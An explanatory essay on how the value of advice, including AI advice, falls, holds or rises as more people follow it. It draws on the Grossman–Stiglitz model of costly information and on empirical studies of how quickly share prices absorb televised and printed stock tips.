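# How much value is left in AI advice once it is widely acted upon

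## What advice is worth, and how other people's use of it changes that

Advice is a forecast or recommendation that someone can act on, such as a weather report, a diagnosis or a share tip. Decision theorists value it as the result a person can expect with the advice minus the result the same person can expect without it. For some advice, that difference depends heavily on how many other people act on it too. A share tip is worth less after a thousand buyers have heard it, and advice about which technical standard to adopt may be useless until other people follow it. A correct diagnosis, however, helps the thousandth patient as much as the first. This matters in practice for AI advice because a single model can give the same recommendation to a very large number of people on the same day.

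### The value of advice to one person

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the definition with an umbrella. The loss is 100 if you leave it at home and it rains, 50 if you carry it and the day stays dry, and zero otherwise. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Without a forecast, the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home, with an average loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30 a day (always carrying it would give 0.7 × 50 = 35). A perfect forecast reduces the loss to zero, so it is worth 30 a day.

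A weaker forecast might only ever put the chance of rain at 25% or 32%. Carrying the umbrella is worthwhile only when the chance is above one third, so someone using this forecast would never carry it, and the forecast would be worth nothing even if it were perfectly calibrated. As Hirshleifer wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), "Information is of value only if it can affect action."

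*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of an AI's advice as the best expected result from the person's information and the AI's together, minus the best expected result from the person's information alone. An AI that is excellent by itself can therefore add almost nothing for a doctor who has already read the same test results. It can also add more than it would be worth by itself. If a disease is very rare, for example, the doctor's evidence and the AI's may each be too weak to justify treatment, but strong enough together. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) also subtracts the practical cost of giving the advice.

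Textbooks usually add that information can never have a negative value, since one can always ignore it. This is true of an ideal user. Amin and colleagues show how it fails for people who treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both rest on the same evidence, and so count that evidence twice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, find a problem even for a user who reasons correctly. In their example a treatment is worth 3 to a severely ill patient and 1 to a low-risk patient, and does harm worth 3 to a patient who should not have it. Without advice, the doctor gathers diagnostic information first. Advice can leave the doctor confident enough to skip that step, and then the final decisions get worse on average, although the doctor saves some effort. (With only two possible states of the patient, they prove, this cannot happen.)

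### Three measures of value

None of that involves other users. To bring them in, let λ be the share acting on the advice: the fraction of the people concerned who receive it and follow it, from 0 to 1. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied either-or choices where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. He drew one curve for the payoff to each choice and a dotted line for the total or average. The same picture works for advice. Let F(λ) be the average result for a follower when a share λ follows, and N(λ) the average result for a non-follower. Three quantities then matter:

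- The gain from following, V(λ) = F(λ) − N(λ), is what one person gains by following the advice rather than not, when a share λ already follows it.
- The users' net gain, G(λ) = F(λ) − N(0), is how much better off followers are than they would be if nobody had the advice.
- The total gain, W(λ), is the gain to everyone affected, followers or not, compared with nobody having the advice. If the advice touches nobody outside the group, the average per person is λF(λ) + (1 − λ)N(λ) − N(0).

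A person deciding whether to follow advice needs to know only V, the gap between Schelling's two curves, but V is a poor guide to whether the advice has done anyone any good. Epidemiologists studying vaccination have long had to separate these quantities. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, following Hudgens and Halloran, sets out direct, total and overall effects, which correspond to V, G and W. Suppose that 20% of people fall ill when no vaccine is in use, and that a lone vaccinated person would run a 4% risk. Once half the population is vaccinated, the disease spreads less, and the risks are 10% for the unvaccinated and 2% for the vaccinated. V has dropped from 16 percentage points to 8, but G has risen from 16 to 18. Average illness has fallen from 20% to 6%, so W is 14. G differs from V by the change in outcomes for those who did not follow: G(λ) = V(λ)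 + [N(λ) − N(0)].

The bracket can also be negative. Schelling's title refers to hockey players who went without helmets, partly because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. If they were right, the advice "play without a helmet" has a positive V no matter how many players follow it. But when everyone follows it, no one gains an edge and the head injuries remain, so G is negative. One player told *Newsweek* in 1969 that not wearing a helmet was foolish, and that he didn't wear one because the others didn't.

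### Advice that falls, stays flat or rises in value

The simplest sorting of advice is by what V does as λ grows.

For the falling case, take a share that is worth 110 and sells at 100 because some good news has not reached the market. An adviser tells some investors to buy. Their buying lifts the price to 100 + 10λ, and a follower who pays that price for something worth 110 gains

V(λ) = 110 − (100 + 10λ) = 10(1 − λ).

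The first buyer makes 10. When half the investors follow the advice, each follower makes 5, and when all of them do, nobody makes anything. If non-followers stay out of the share, G equals V. W is zero throughout, because the share pays 110 to whoever ends up holding it, and trading only determines who that is and what they paid.

If the figure of 110 already allows for risk and for the time spent waiting, the first buyer's 10 is all excess return, or alpha, which is return above what is due for the risk taken. When half the investors follow, the price is 105, and a stranger who has never heard the news can learn something from that price. This is what economists mean when they say that prices reflect information. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, gives the example of an investor who visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders. By trading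 on the discovery, the investor puts into the price a fact that no public record contained. Prices are always an imperfect guide to such facts, because people also buy and sell for reasons unrelated to what the asset is worth, such as to pay a tax bill. Economists call this noise trading. A price of 105 might mean good news, or it might mean that a few people had cash to invest. Without such noise, and with λ at 1, the price would reveal everything in the tip and nobody would pay for the tip, which is the starting point of Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's argument about costly information.

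Hirshleifer worked out an example where V is large and W is zero. Everyone owns claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. One person learns privately that the year will be good, sells their bad-year claims at the going price before others learn they are worthless, and buys 133 more units of good-year corn. If everyone learns the same thing, prices move at once and everyone still ends up with 200 units, so the forecast is worth nothing to the community. Hirshleifer then let people give up a little corn now to grow more for one kind of year or the other. A public forecast now has some social value, because people invest for the year that is coming and end up with 202.5 units instead of 200. A lone insider would end up with 337.5. So a forecast can be worth a lot to a few people while it is scarce, but only a little to each person once everybody has it.

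V can fall without reaching zero. In Shimao's simulated markets, where neural networks forecast and trade, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger AI fell by 44% as adoption spread. V can also fall outside finance. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) considers creators who draw ideas from an AI model whose output clusters more tightly than people's own ideas. When one other creator uses the same model, the private benefit of AI must offset 12.4% to 28.2% of the value of being distinctive, depending on the model and the task. When 25 others use it, the benefit must offset nearly all of that value.

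An example of the flat case is a wound dressing that cuts the risk of infection from 10% to 4% for anyone who uses it. V is 6 percentage points at every λ. Other people's dressings don't affect one's own wound, so G is also 6, and W grows with the number of users. Statisticians call this condition "no interference", meaning that one person's outcome does not depend on the treatment others receive. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* points out that the condition usually fails for infectious diseases. It could also fail for wounds if the treatment were an antibiotic and heavy use bred resistant bacteria.

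For advice to become more valuable as more people follow it, it has to concern a common standard, such as Schelling's examples of passing on the left or the right and going on daylight saving time. Suppose everybody uses an old file format, which is worth 10 times the share of people on it to each user. A new format is slightly better, at 12 times the share on it, and an adviser recommends switching. If λ is the share who have switched, a follower gets 12λ and a non-follower gets 10(1 − λ), so the value of following the advice is V(λ) = 22λ − 10. The first person to switch loses 10. Switching becomes worthwhile once about 45% have switched, and the advice is worth 12 to the last person deciding if everyone else has switched.

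The figure of 12 overstates the benefit of the advice, because most of it is the penalty for being the only one still using the old format. Followers end up 2 better off than if nobody had the advice. At the halfway point, V is already positive, but followers are 4 worse off than before anyone switched. The table gives all three examples, with W averaged over everyone affected.

| Advice | Measure | λ = 0 | λ = ½ | λ = 1 |
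|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the share | V | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| | G | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the dressing | V | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | G | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | W | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Switch format | V | −10 | 1 | 12 |
| | G | −10 | −4 | 2 |
| | W | 0 | −4.5 | 2 |

### Anti-inductive domains

Induction is reasoning from past regularities to future ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), which seems to have introduced the term "anti-inductive", describes a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard statistical rule, puts the chance of another head at ten elevenths. In finance, Yudkowsky wrote, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty if everyone else saw the nine heads too. His real example was the Dow, an index of large American companies' share prices, which once tended to drop on Fridays and rise on Mondays.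 The effect went away after someone noticed and published it.

The blogger Scott Alexander later used the word more widely. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), he calls a thing anti-inductive if it "fights back against your attempts to understand it". His example is a stock market that is always low on Tuesdays until people notice and buy then, which removes the pattern. More generally, a domain is anti-inductive when finding and using a pattern tends to destroy it. One of Yudkowsky's commenters put bacteria in the same class, since an antibiotic selects for the strains it cannot kill.

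Another commenter, writing as behemoth, objected to the coin example. Traders' beliefs cannot change the coin's bias, so the tenth flip still has a ten-elevenths chance of heads, but they do change the price of a bet on it. A contract that pays $1 on heads should cost about 91 cents, and at that price nobody expects to profit by buying it. Nor can anyone predict whether the price will rise or fall on average. By the same rule, a tenth head would raise the price of a contract on the following flip to eleven twelfths, and a tail would lower it to ten twelfths. Weighted by their chances, these average exactly ten elevenths, which is the current price. The commenter credited Paul Samuelson with the first proof of the general result, in 1965. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the coin as a humorous exaggeration, and added a note to the essay saying so.

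For any forecaster, human or machine, future events can stay predictable even when future price changes do not. Unless a forecast alters the event itself, it is as accurate with a million readers as with one. Wide use removes only the profit from trading on it, and only if someone can make money by trading the pattern away. A commenter called dankane gave the example of two shares of the same Google stock, whose prices move together, and doubted that pointing this out would ever make the prices diverge.

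### Advice that was never good

Advice can disappoint because V has fallen or because the advice was wrong all along, and the two are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky cited the mortgage crisis as a case where people's belief in a pattern destroyed it. Investors thought that mortgage defaults were uncorrelated, rushed to buy pools of mortgages, and so helped make defaults rise together. The commenter Vilhelm_S replied that defaults had been more correlated than the models assumed from the start, and that "they were just bad models." Another commenter answered that losses on the pools could themselves have spread defaults by hurting firms whose employees had mortgages to pay. Both may be true. The distinction matters in practice because keeping advice among a few people helps only if the advice was good to begin with.

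In the share example, returns fall by the same amount as the tip spreads, whether the tip is true or false. Suppose it was false and the share was only ever worth 100. Followers buy anyway, the price still rises to 100 + 10λ, and each of them overpays by 10λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, V falls from 0 to −10, whereas with the true tip it fell from 10 to 0. A drop in returns as advice spreads therefore doesn't prove that the advice was ever good. The level of the returns does distinguish the two cases. When half the investors follow, each follower gains 5 if the tip was true and loses 5 if it was false.

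## The Grossman–Stiglitz argument: why some reward for information must remain

In the share example, a true tip was worth 10 to the first buyer and nothing once everybody had acted on it. Suppose somebody has to pay for research to discover the good news. If everyone else will have it too, the research earns nothing and nobody will pay for it. But if nobody pays, the news stays undiscovered, the share still sells at 100, and the research is worth 10 again.

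Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) turned this circle into a theory in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices reflected everything research can find out, anyone could learn it free by looking at the price, so traders would stop paying for research and prices would have nothing to reflect. A market with costly research can therefore settle only somewhere between prices that reflect all of this information and prices that reflect none. Grossman and Stiglitz called this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are wrong by just enough for research to pay for itself.

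Grossman and Stiglitz were challenging the efficient markets hypothesis, associated with Eugene Fama, which holds that prices fully reflect all available information. Its supporters knew that free information was enough to make this true. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that it was also necessary, and that markets serve little purpose when information is free. They had hoped to prove this for markets in general but could not, so they worked out one example in full.

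### The model step by step

Traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. The safe asset pays no interest, an assumption that keeps the algebra short. The risky asset pays u = θ + ε, where θ and ε are independent and normally distributed. Traders can learn θ through research at a cost c, but nobody can foresee ε. A share λ of traders, called informed, pay to learn θ. The rest see only the risky asset's price, P.

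All traders have the same constant risk aversion, a, which means that the size of their bets doesn't depend on how rich they are. (Formally, the utility of wealth W is −e^(−aW).) The best amount to hold is then the expected payoff minus the price, divided by a times the variance of the payoff:

- An informed trader holds (θ − P) / (a·Var(ε)).
- An uninformed trader holds (E[u|P] − P) / (a·Var(u|P)), where "|P" means "given the price".

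Uninformed traders have watched the market long enough to know how prices and payoffs are related, so they use the price as evidence about θ.

What stops them from reading θ straight off the price is noise. The supply of the asset per trader, x, varies at random, and traders cannot observe it. The price settles where total demand equals x. Uninformed traders know their own demand, so they can subtract it and work out what the informed bought minus what came to market. That tells them the value of

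θ − (a·Var(ε)/λ)·x

and nothing more. If the price is high, θ may be high or the asset may just be scarce that day. The larger λ is, the more weight informed buying has against the random supply, and the more clearly the price shows θ.

The gain from being informed comes from comparing the two kinds of trader at the same price. Someone who expects a payoff μ with variance v, and who holds the best amount, has expected utility proportional to −exp[−(μ − P)²/2v]. For an informed trader, μ is θ and v is Var(ε). A trader deciding whether to pay does not yet know what θ will turn out to be, and so has to average over all the values it might take given the price. With normal distributions, the average comes out as the uninformed trader's expected utility multiplied by the square root of Var(u|θ)/Var(u|P). Utility is negative here, so multiplying by a number below 1 is an improvement. Paying c multiplies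 utility by e^(ac), which makes it worse. The two effects cancel when c equals

V(λ) = (1/2a)·ln[Var(u|P) / Var(u|θ)].

This is the gain from being informed, measured in money, before subtracting the cost of the information. It depends only on how much uncertainty remains after observing the price compared with how much remains after observing θ.

Two more symbols make the formula easier to use. Let n = Var(θ)/Var(ε), which measures how good the research is, and let ρ be the correlation of the price with θ. The variance left after seeing the price is Var(ε) + (1 − ρ²)·Var(θ), so the gain is (1/2a)·ln[1 + n(1 − ρ²)]. If some traders pay and others don't, neither group can be better off than the other, or people would switch. The gain must therefore equal c, and so

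1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

The left side is the part of θ that the price does not reveal. It can't be zero unless c is zero. The amount of noise does not appear on the right side, which Grossman and Stiglitz called remarkable. More noise makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it, and their trading makes the price exactly as informative as before.

### A worked example

Let a = 1, let θ and ε each have a variance of 1, and let supply have a variance of 0.04. The gain from being informed is about 0.347 when no other traders are, 0.294 when a tenth are, 0.065 when half are, and 0.019 when all are. For scale, a typical surprise in θ is 1. Over four-fifths of the gain has gone by the time half of traders are informed.

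Setting the gain equal to the cost gives λ. In the table, ρ² measures how much of θ the price reveals, from 0 to 1. The last two columns are averages per trader in the market, informed or not. Noise traders are the people whose trades create the random supply, and the last column assumes that their sales and purchases average out to zero.

| Cost c | Share informed, λ | Price accuracy, ρ² | Spent on research | Lost by noise traders |
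|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.028 | 0.132 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.041 | 0.127 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.038 | 0.093 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

When research costs 0.40, it is too expensive even for a trader who would be the only one to have it. When it costs 0.10, about 38% of traders pay for it, and the asset's price reveals 78% of θ. If the typical supply shock is twice as large, the share who pay doubles to 75%, but the asset's price still reveals 78% of θ.

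As the noise falls, λ shrinks towards zero and the price stays equally informative. With no noise at all, the market has no equilibrium, which is the strict form of the paradox. If anyone is informed, the price reveals θ and the gain from being informed is zero, less than the 0.10 they paid. If nobody is informed, the gain is 0.347, so people buy the information.

### When everybody buys it

When the research costs less than about 0.019, all traders buy it. If it costs 0.01, a trader who stopped buying it would save 0.01 but lose 0.019, because the asset's price, though very informative, depends on the random supply as well as θ. The research is therefore worth more than it costs, but it gives no trader an advantage over the others, since they all know the same θ and hold the same amount of the asset. Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out that such markets will be thin, because people with the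 same beliefs have little reason to trade with one another.

The users' net gain, G, is negative here. With nobody informed, each trader gets about 0.038 from taking part in this market, as a reward for buying a risky asset from noise traders who want to sell, or selling it to those who want to buy. With everybody informed, the asset is less risky, competition shrinks the reward to 0.020, and each trader keeps 0.010 after paying for research. They would all be better off if θ could not be discovered, but a trader who alone didn't know it would do worse than the others.

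### Who pays the informed

The profits come from the noise traders. When research costs 0.10, an informed trader makes 0.233 on average before paying for it, and an uninformed trader makes 0.009. Noise traders lose 0.093 per trader in the market, which covers both groups' profits. After paying for the research, the informed still make more on average than the uninformed, but they take much bigger risks, so the two groups end up equally satisfied. The uninformed would have made more, 0.080 each, in a market without informed traders.

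Noise traders, such as a fund that has to invest money savers sent it this month, lose money because they tend to buy when the price is high and sell when it is low, partly because their own trades move the price. They lose the most when research is fairly expensive, because the few traders who have it make everyone else wary of taking the other side of a trade. Their losses shrink as research gets cheaper, falling to 0.040 when everyone is informed. So in this model, noise traders get much of the benefit of cheap information even though they never use it.

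None of this shows that the research is good for society, a question Grossman and Stiglitz explicitly left for later work. In their model, as in Hirshleifer's corn example without replanting, the asset pays the same no matter who knows about it, while the research uses up real resources. Arnold and Zelzner, in *The Allocation of Talent to Financial Trading versus Entrepreneurship*, extended the model to an economy where people choose between trading and starting businesses, and concluded that trading attracts too much talent.

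### Does the argument depend on noise traders?

Dow and Gorton (2006) describe noise traders in *Noise Traders* as agents whose existence theorists have hypothesised. Theorists needed them for more than Grossman and Stiglitz's purpose. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, trade and common knowledge* that risk-averse traders who have already shared out their risks as well as they can will not trade on private information they then receive. Anyone offered a deal would wonder what the other side knows and refuse it. Some traders must therefore have another reason to be in the market, or the informed have nobody to trade with.

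One reply is to give noise traders a rational reason to trade. In some later models, each trader's existing holdings change unpredictably, so some have to sell or buy to get back to a comfortable level of risk. These trades make the price noisy even though everyone is rational.

A more radical reply is that noise may be unnecessary. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, proves that prices reveal all of traders' evidence only under the constant risk aversion that Grossman and Stiglitz assumed. With any other preference, traders' demands combine in a way that prevents even a careful reader of the price from recovering all the evidence. Breugem numerically solved a case with three private signals and traders who, more realistically, bet more as they get richer. Information kept a positive value without noise traders. If this is right, the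 strict paradox is partly a product of a mathematically convenient assumption, but the practical conclusion gets stronger, because a reward for research survives in more kinds of market.

### Do traders ignore their own effect on prices?

The traders in the model know that prices carry information, yet each assumes that their own buying has no effect on the price. Martin Hellwig called this a kind of schizophrenia in 1980. His criticism is fair for a market of ten traders, who should each notice their effect on the price, but it doesn't apply when there are so many traders that each one's effect is negligible.

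*On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) reviews what happens when traders do account for their own effect on prices. Albert Kyle found in 1989 that as noise vanishes, informed traders trade less and less to avoid revealing what they know, so prices never fully reveal their information. Matthew Jackson showed in 1991 that, under special assumptions, prices can reveal everything and traders will still pay for information, because a trader who stopped paying would change the price and could not count on learning the same information from it for free. Large traders can therefore have a reason to do research even where the 1980 model gives them none.

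### How quickly do others learn from the price?

Hellwig's more damaging objection concerns timing. In the 1980 model, uninformed traders learn from a price before anyone has traded at it. Hellwig (1982), in *Zur Informationseffizienz des Kapitalmarktes* ("On the informational efficiency of the capital market"), supposes instead that they learn only from prices at which people have already traded, which gives informed traders a short head start.

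In Hellwig's model, dividends drift up and down at random, and in each period a few traders get advance news of them. Everyone else infers the news from the price one period later. As the periods get shorter, less can happen in each one, so the price comes arbitrarily close to reflecting all the news. The informed traders' advantage shrinks, but so does the risk of holding the asset until the others catch up. They therefore trade in much larger amounts, and their expected profit per period approaches a positive figure instead of zero. Because only a few traders have the latest news at any moment, those profits cost the rest of the market almost nothing.

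This overturns Grossman and Stiglitz's conclusion that costly information keeps prices from being even approximately right, but not their conclusion that research has to earn something. Research does earn something in Hellwig's market, but the reward goes to whoever is early, and a reader of prices can be nearly as well informed a moment later. Other economists reached a similar result by a different route. In *The revelation of information in strategic market games* (1987), better-informed players always do better, although following past prices earns nothing.

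Hellwig's result has two weak points. As the periods shrink, informed traders' positions grow without limit, which assumes they can borrow freely and trade huge amounts without moving the price. The result also assumes that news arrives smoothly, but a takeover bid or a failed drug trial can move a price by a third in one step, and traders who learn of it a minute early can profit greatly.

### Is there only one thing to know?

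In the 1980 model there is a single fact, θ, that anyone can buy. Diamond and Verrecchia objected that real information comes in scattered pieces, and that combining them is much of what prices are for. If a thousand traders each know a little, the price can reflect more than any of them knows. If anything, this makes free-riding more tempting, because the price is then a better guide than a trader's own research.

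Vives changes a different assumption, that the asset is worth the same to everyone. When a bank bids for cash at a central bank's auction, part of the cash's value is common to all banks and part depends on that bank's own needs. The bank learns about both parts from the same research. The auction price can reveal the common part but not the bank's own needs, so the bank has a reason to do the research even if the price pools everyone's information perfectly. This result doesn't require noise traders. The reward disappears only when the banks' valuations are too closely correlated, and that threshold depends on the cost of research. If the first bit of research costs next to nothing, it is worthwhile at any correlation short of perfect.

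The most useful objection for advice in general is probably that the Grossman–Stiglitz argument applies most strongly to advice about something worth the same to everyone, such as whether a share is underpriced. Advice on whether that share suits one person's debts, taxes and retirement date stays valuable because no price can reveal the answer.

### What cheap AI analysis does in the model

Much of what investors pay for in AI is a lower cost of becoming informed (c). *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) points out that public news can be free to read but expensive to interpret when it is full of negations, legal qualifiers and small numerical changes. A language model helps its user only to the extent that it cuts this cost more than competitors' tools do.

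Suppose AI cuts the cost of analysis from 0.10 to 0.02. In the worked example, the share of informed traders rises from 38% to 97%, and prices reveal 96% of θ instead of 78%. The gain from being informed also falls to 0.02, because it must equal the cost as long as some traders stay uninformed. The first traders to get the cheaper tool do very well because the others still pay 0.10. Once everyone can get it, most of the saving has gone into more accurate prices.

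Better analysis at the same cost, by contrast, can have fewer buyers. If research in the example can predict 90% of the variance in the payoff instead of half, with total variance and everything else unchanged, the first user's gain more than triples, from 0.347 to 1.15. But at a cost of 0.10, the share of traders who buy the research falls from 38% to 19%. Informed traders now bet so heavily on what they know that the price reveals nearly all of it, so other traders have less reason to buy the research.

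The model has only one θ, however, and AI does not make all research cheaper to the same degree. Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, found that mutual funds that adopted AI gathered more information about companies' near-term earnings and less about their long-term prospects. Share prices became more informative about the first and less informative about the second. (Shimao's model of AI trading contains a related effect, in which more computing power applied to public data makes prices a noisier guide to private information.)

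### The CFA Institute's version of the paradox

In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, Simonian (2026) argues that cheap AI analysis might make prices less accurate. Simonian accepts that the cost of processing public information is heading towards zero, but says it is replaced by the cost of checking whether a pattern is real. An investor can now have a language model test 10,000 possible signals. At the usual 5% level of significance, about 500 will look genuine by chance. If many investors search the same data with similar tools, they will trade on the same false patterns, and prices will move for no good reason. Those who pay for proper checking profit from those who don't, and the market settles where further checking would cost as much as it earns.

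The figure of 500 applies to a test with no correction for the number of attempts. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 10,000. It lets a false signal through in only about one in twenty such searches, but it also misses many weak but genuine signals. Investors can therefore avoid the false patterns only by giving up some real ones, and that loss is enough for the argument. Simonian also raises the harder problem that developers keep updating language models, so the model that produced a signal may no longer exist by the time an investor has enough results to judge it. The report suggests freezing versions of a model for long enough to test them.

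In the 1980 model, people who trade on the false patterns are additional noise traders. The extra noise raises the reward for knowing θ, so more traders pay to learn it, and prices become as accurate as before. This recovery fails only when information is so cheap that every trader already buys it. At a cost of 0.01, for example, doubling the typical size of the supply shocks lowers ρ² from 0.96 to 0.86. Simonian's prediction that the false patterns would make prices less accurate is therefore most plausible where AI analysis has become almost free, or where checking is so difficult that even a good reward attracts few people to do it.

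The report also warns that if investors converge on similar AI models, they will stop making the varied mistakes that gave informed traders someone to trade with. This is in tension with the first claim, that AI adds noise, because it implies that AI removes noise. Both can be true if a few large errors that everyone makes together replace many small, unrelated ones. The 1980 model does not cover the crashes that might follow, and the report's charts of them show simulations rather than estimates from market data.

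Simonian expects one kind of reward to last in any case: the reward for information that language models cannot access, such as a fund's private data, an experienced investor's unwritten judgement, or the terms of an unusual private loan. The cost c of such information has hardly fallen, and the firms that have it can combine it with cheap AI analysis.

### Stiglitz on AI and the supply of information

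Stiglitz returned to the 1980 paradox in a March 2026 interview with *Fortune* (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments could degrade...*). In his view, AI and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are repeating it on a larger scale. He is concerned that AI companies take material from newspapers and other publishers, mostly without paying, so the publishers earn less and do less reporting. Prediction markets and trading algorithms then rely on what the AI models produce, so prices rest on less and less actual research.

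The theory behind these remarks is in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. Publishers in their model live on advertising, which depends on readers' visits. When nobody publishes falsehoods, the amount of true news produced rises and falls with this quantity, raised to a fixed power:

(share of reading time spent with publishers) × (value of news to readers) / (cost of producing it).

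If AI summaries take half of the visits and nothing else changes, the quantity halves. If the output of true news varies as the two-thirds power of that quantity, which the model allows, output drops by 37%. AI could make up for this by halving the cost of reporting. It helps less if it instead lowers the cost of processing and passing on news that somebody else has to gather. When publishers can also invent stories, which is cheaper than reporting, and some readers cannot tell the difference, the share of false news can rise too.

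As in the 1980 model, spreading information more efficiently weakens the reason to collect it. But traders in that model have protections that publishers lack. As informed traders drop out, prices reveal less, and research becomes profitable again for those who remain. They also profit from their own trades before the price reveals their information to everyone else. A newspaper earns money after publication, when an AI system may already have copied the story. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet therefore look to regulation, including stronger intellectual property protection, whereas the 1980 model could leave the reward for research to the market.

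## How fast prices absorb a public stock tip

A share tip on television or in a newspaper reaches its whole audience at about the same moment, and the faster others buy, the less each follower gains. Economists have measured how quickly the gain shrinks for several kinds of tip. They estimate the excess return as the tipped share's return minus that of comparable shares, or of the whole market, over the same period.

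### The first minute

The American business channel CNBC used to air analysts' views of individual companies while the stock market was open, in two segments called Morning Call and Midday Call. In *Market efficiency in real time*, Busse and Green (2002) taped 322 of these reports from June to October 2000 and examined the trades that followed each one. Prices moved within seconds. Trading doubled in the first minute, and the price had fully absorbed a positive report by the end of that minute. People who traded within 15 seconds of a positive Midday Call report made a small profit.

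In *Market Efficiency in Real-Time* (2011), the investment firm Alpha Architect made a rough estimate from the study's charts. Someone who bought at the second of the mention and sold 25 seconds later would have made about 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or perhaps 20 to 30 after costs, which is $20 to $30 on a $10,000 purchase. Prices seemed to take longer to absorb negative reports.

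A trader who acts on a public stock tip within fifteen seconds is probably no longer early. Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur (2016), in *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements*, found that stock index funds and futures respond to surprises in economic statistics within a tenth of a second, and that the profits from trading on those surprises are small and shrinking. Prices may take somewhat longer to absorb a tip, because a computer can read an official statistic more easily than a pundit's opinion.

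### The first two days

The *Wall Street Journal*'s monthly Dartboard column printed share picks by professionals alongside picks made at random. *The "Dartboard" Column* (Barber and Loeffler, 1993) found that the professionals' picks earned an excess return of 4% over two days, nearly twice what earlier research had found for analysts' recommendations, and that trading volume doubled. According to *The Performance of Stocks* (Liang, Ramchander and Sharma, 1995), the gains came on the day of publication and the day after.

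Readers could not have earned the full 4%. A daily return is usually measured from the previous day's closing price, and people who saw the tip in the morning paper could no longer buy at that price. Part of the rise also reversed later, so a reader who bought at the end of the second day had missed the gain and faced some of the loss.

### Overnight: the case of *Mad Money*

*Market Madness?* (Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams, 2009; journal version 2012) is the most detailed study of a single source of tips. It covers 391 shares that Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, recommended for the first time on CNBC's *Mad Money* between November 2005 and June 2006. The show aired at 6 p.m., after the New York Stock Exchange had closed, and by the next morning's opening the shares had risen by an average of 3.38% more than comparable ones.

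In electronic after-hours trading, the rise came between 6 and 7 p.m., while the show was on air. The producers usually taped it earlier in the day, but prices did not respond during the taping, so there is little sign that insiders traded ahead of the audience. A viewer who waited for the exchange to open paid a price that already included the whole jump.

Audience figures make this an unusually direct test of how the gain falls as λ rises. The 6 p.m. broadcast averaged 213,000 viewers. When about 34,000 more households with incomes above $60,000 watched (one standard deviation), the overnight jump was more than 80 basis points larger. The number of low-income viewers made no detectable difference. Each pick also moved less on nights when Cramer recommended more shares, presumably because viewers split their money between them. For share tips, λ is therefore a better guide if it weights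 people by how much they can invest.

### Lasting changes and overshoots

A price rise after a tip can mean that the tip contained information, or that followers pushed the price too far, or both. Take again the share that is worth 110 and sells at 100, but suppose that eager buyers lift the price by 15λ instead of 10λ. The gain from following is then

V(λ) = 110 − (100 + 15λ) = 10 − 15λ.

The first buyer still makes 10. The gain reaches zero once two-thirds of investors have bought, and the last buyer pays 115 and loses 5 when the price returns to 110. Because the tip was true, 10 points of the rise are permanent. If the tip had contained no information, the whole rise would reverse.

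Cramer's picks show both patterns. When the recommendation was the only news about a company, the excess return was 3.8% at first but only 1.1% after 50 trading days. When there was other news in the three days around the show, it rose from 2.0% to 2.7%. A viewer who bought a no-news share after the jump lost about 2.6% in a little over two months. Engelberg and colleagues found a similar result in a separate calculation, where buying these shares a day late and holding them for 50 trading days lost 1.1% a month. Even including the initial jump, they found no reliable excess return from owning Cramer's picks, though their sample was short, at just over seven months of tips.

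Companies in the news tend to be larger, and larger companies' shares jump less, so the comparison between news and no news is partly a comparison between large and small companies. But Tetlock found the same pattern much more widely. Among American companies from 1979 to 2007, price moves on days with news reversed 38% less over the next ten days than moves on days without news.

Attention alone can also move a price a long way. Engelberg and colleagues cite the cancer drug company EntreMed, whose share price tripled in 1998 after a favourable front-page story in the *New York Times*. All the information in the story had come out five months earlier in *Nature* and elsewhere.

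Fewer people seem to act on tips to sell than on tips to buy. The published version of *Market Madness?* reports only weak price effects from Cramer's sell recommendations. *How Mad Is Mad Money?* (Bolster, Trahan and Venkateswaran, 2012) found that these effects lasted, while the effects of his buy recommendations reversed. One likely reason fewer people follow sell tips is that any viewer with cash can buy a share, but only those who already own it can easily sell.

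### Weeks and months: brokers' ratings

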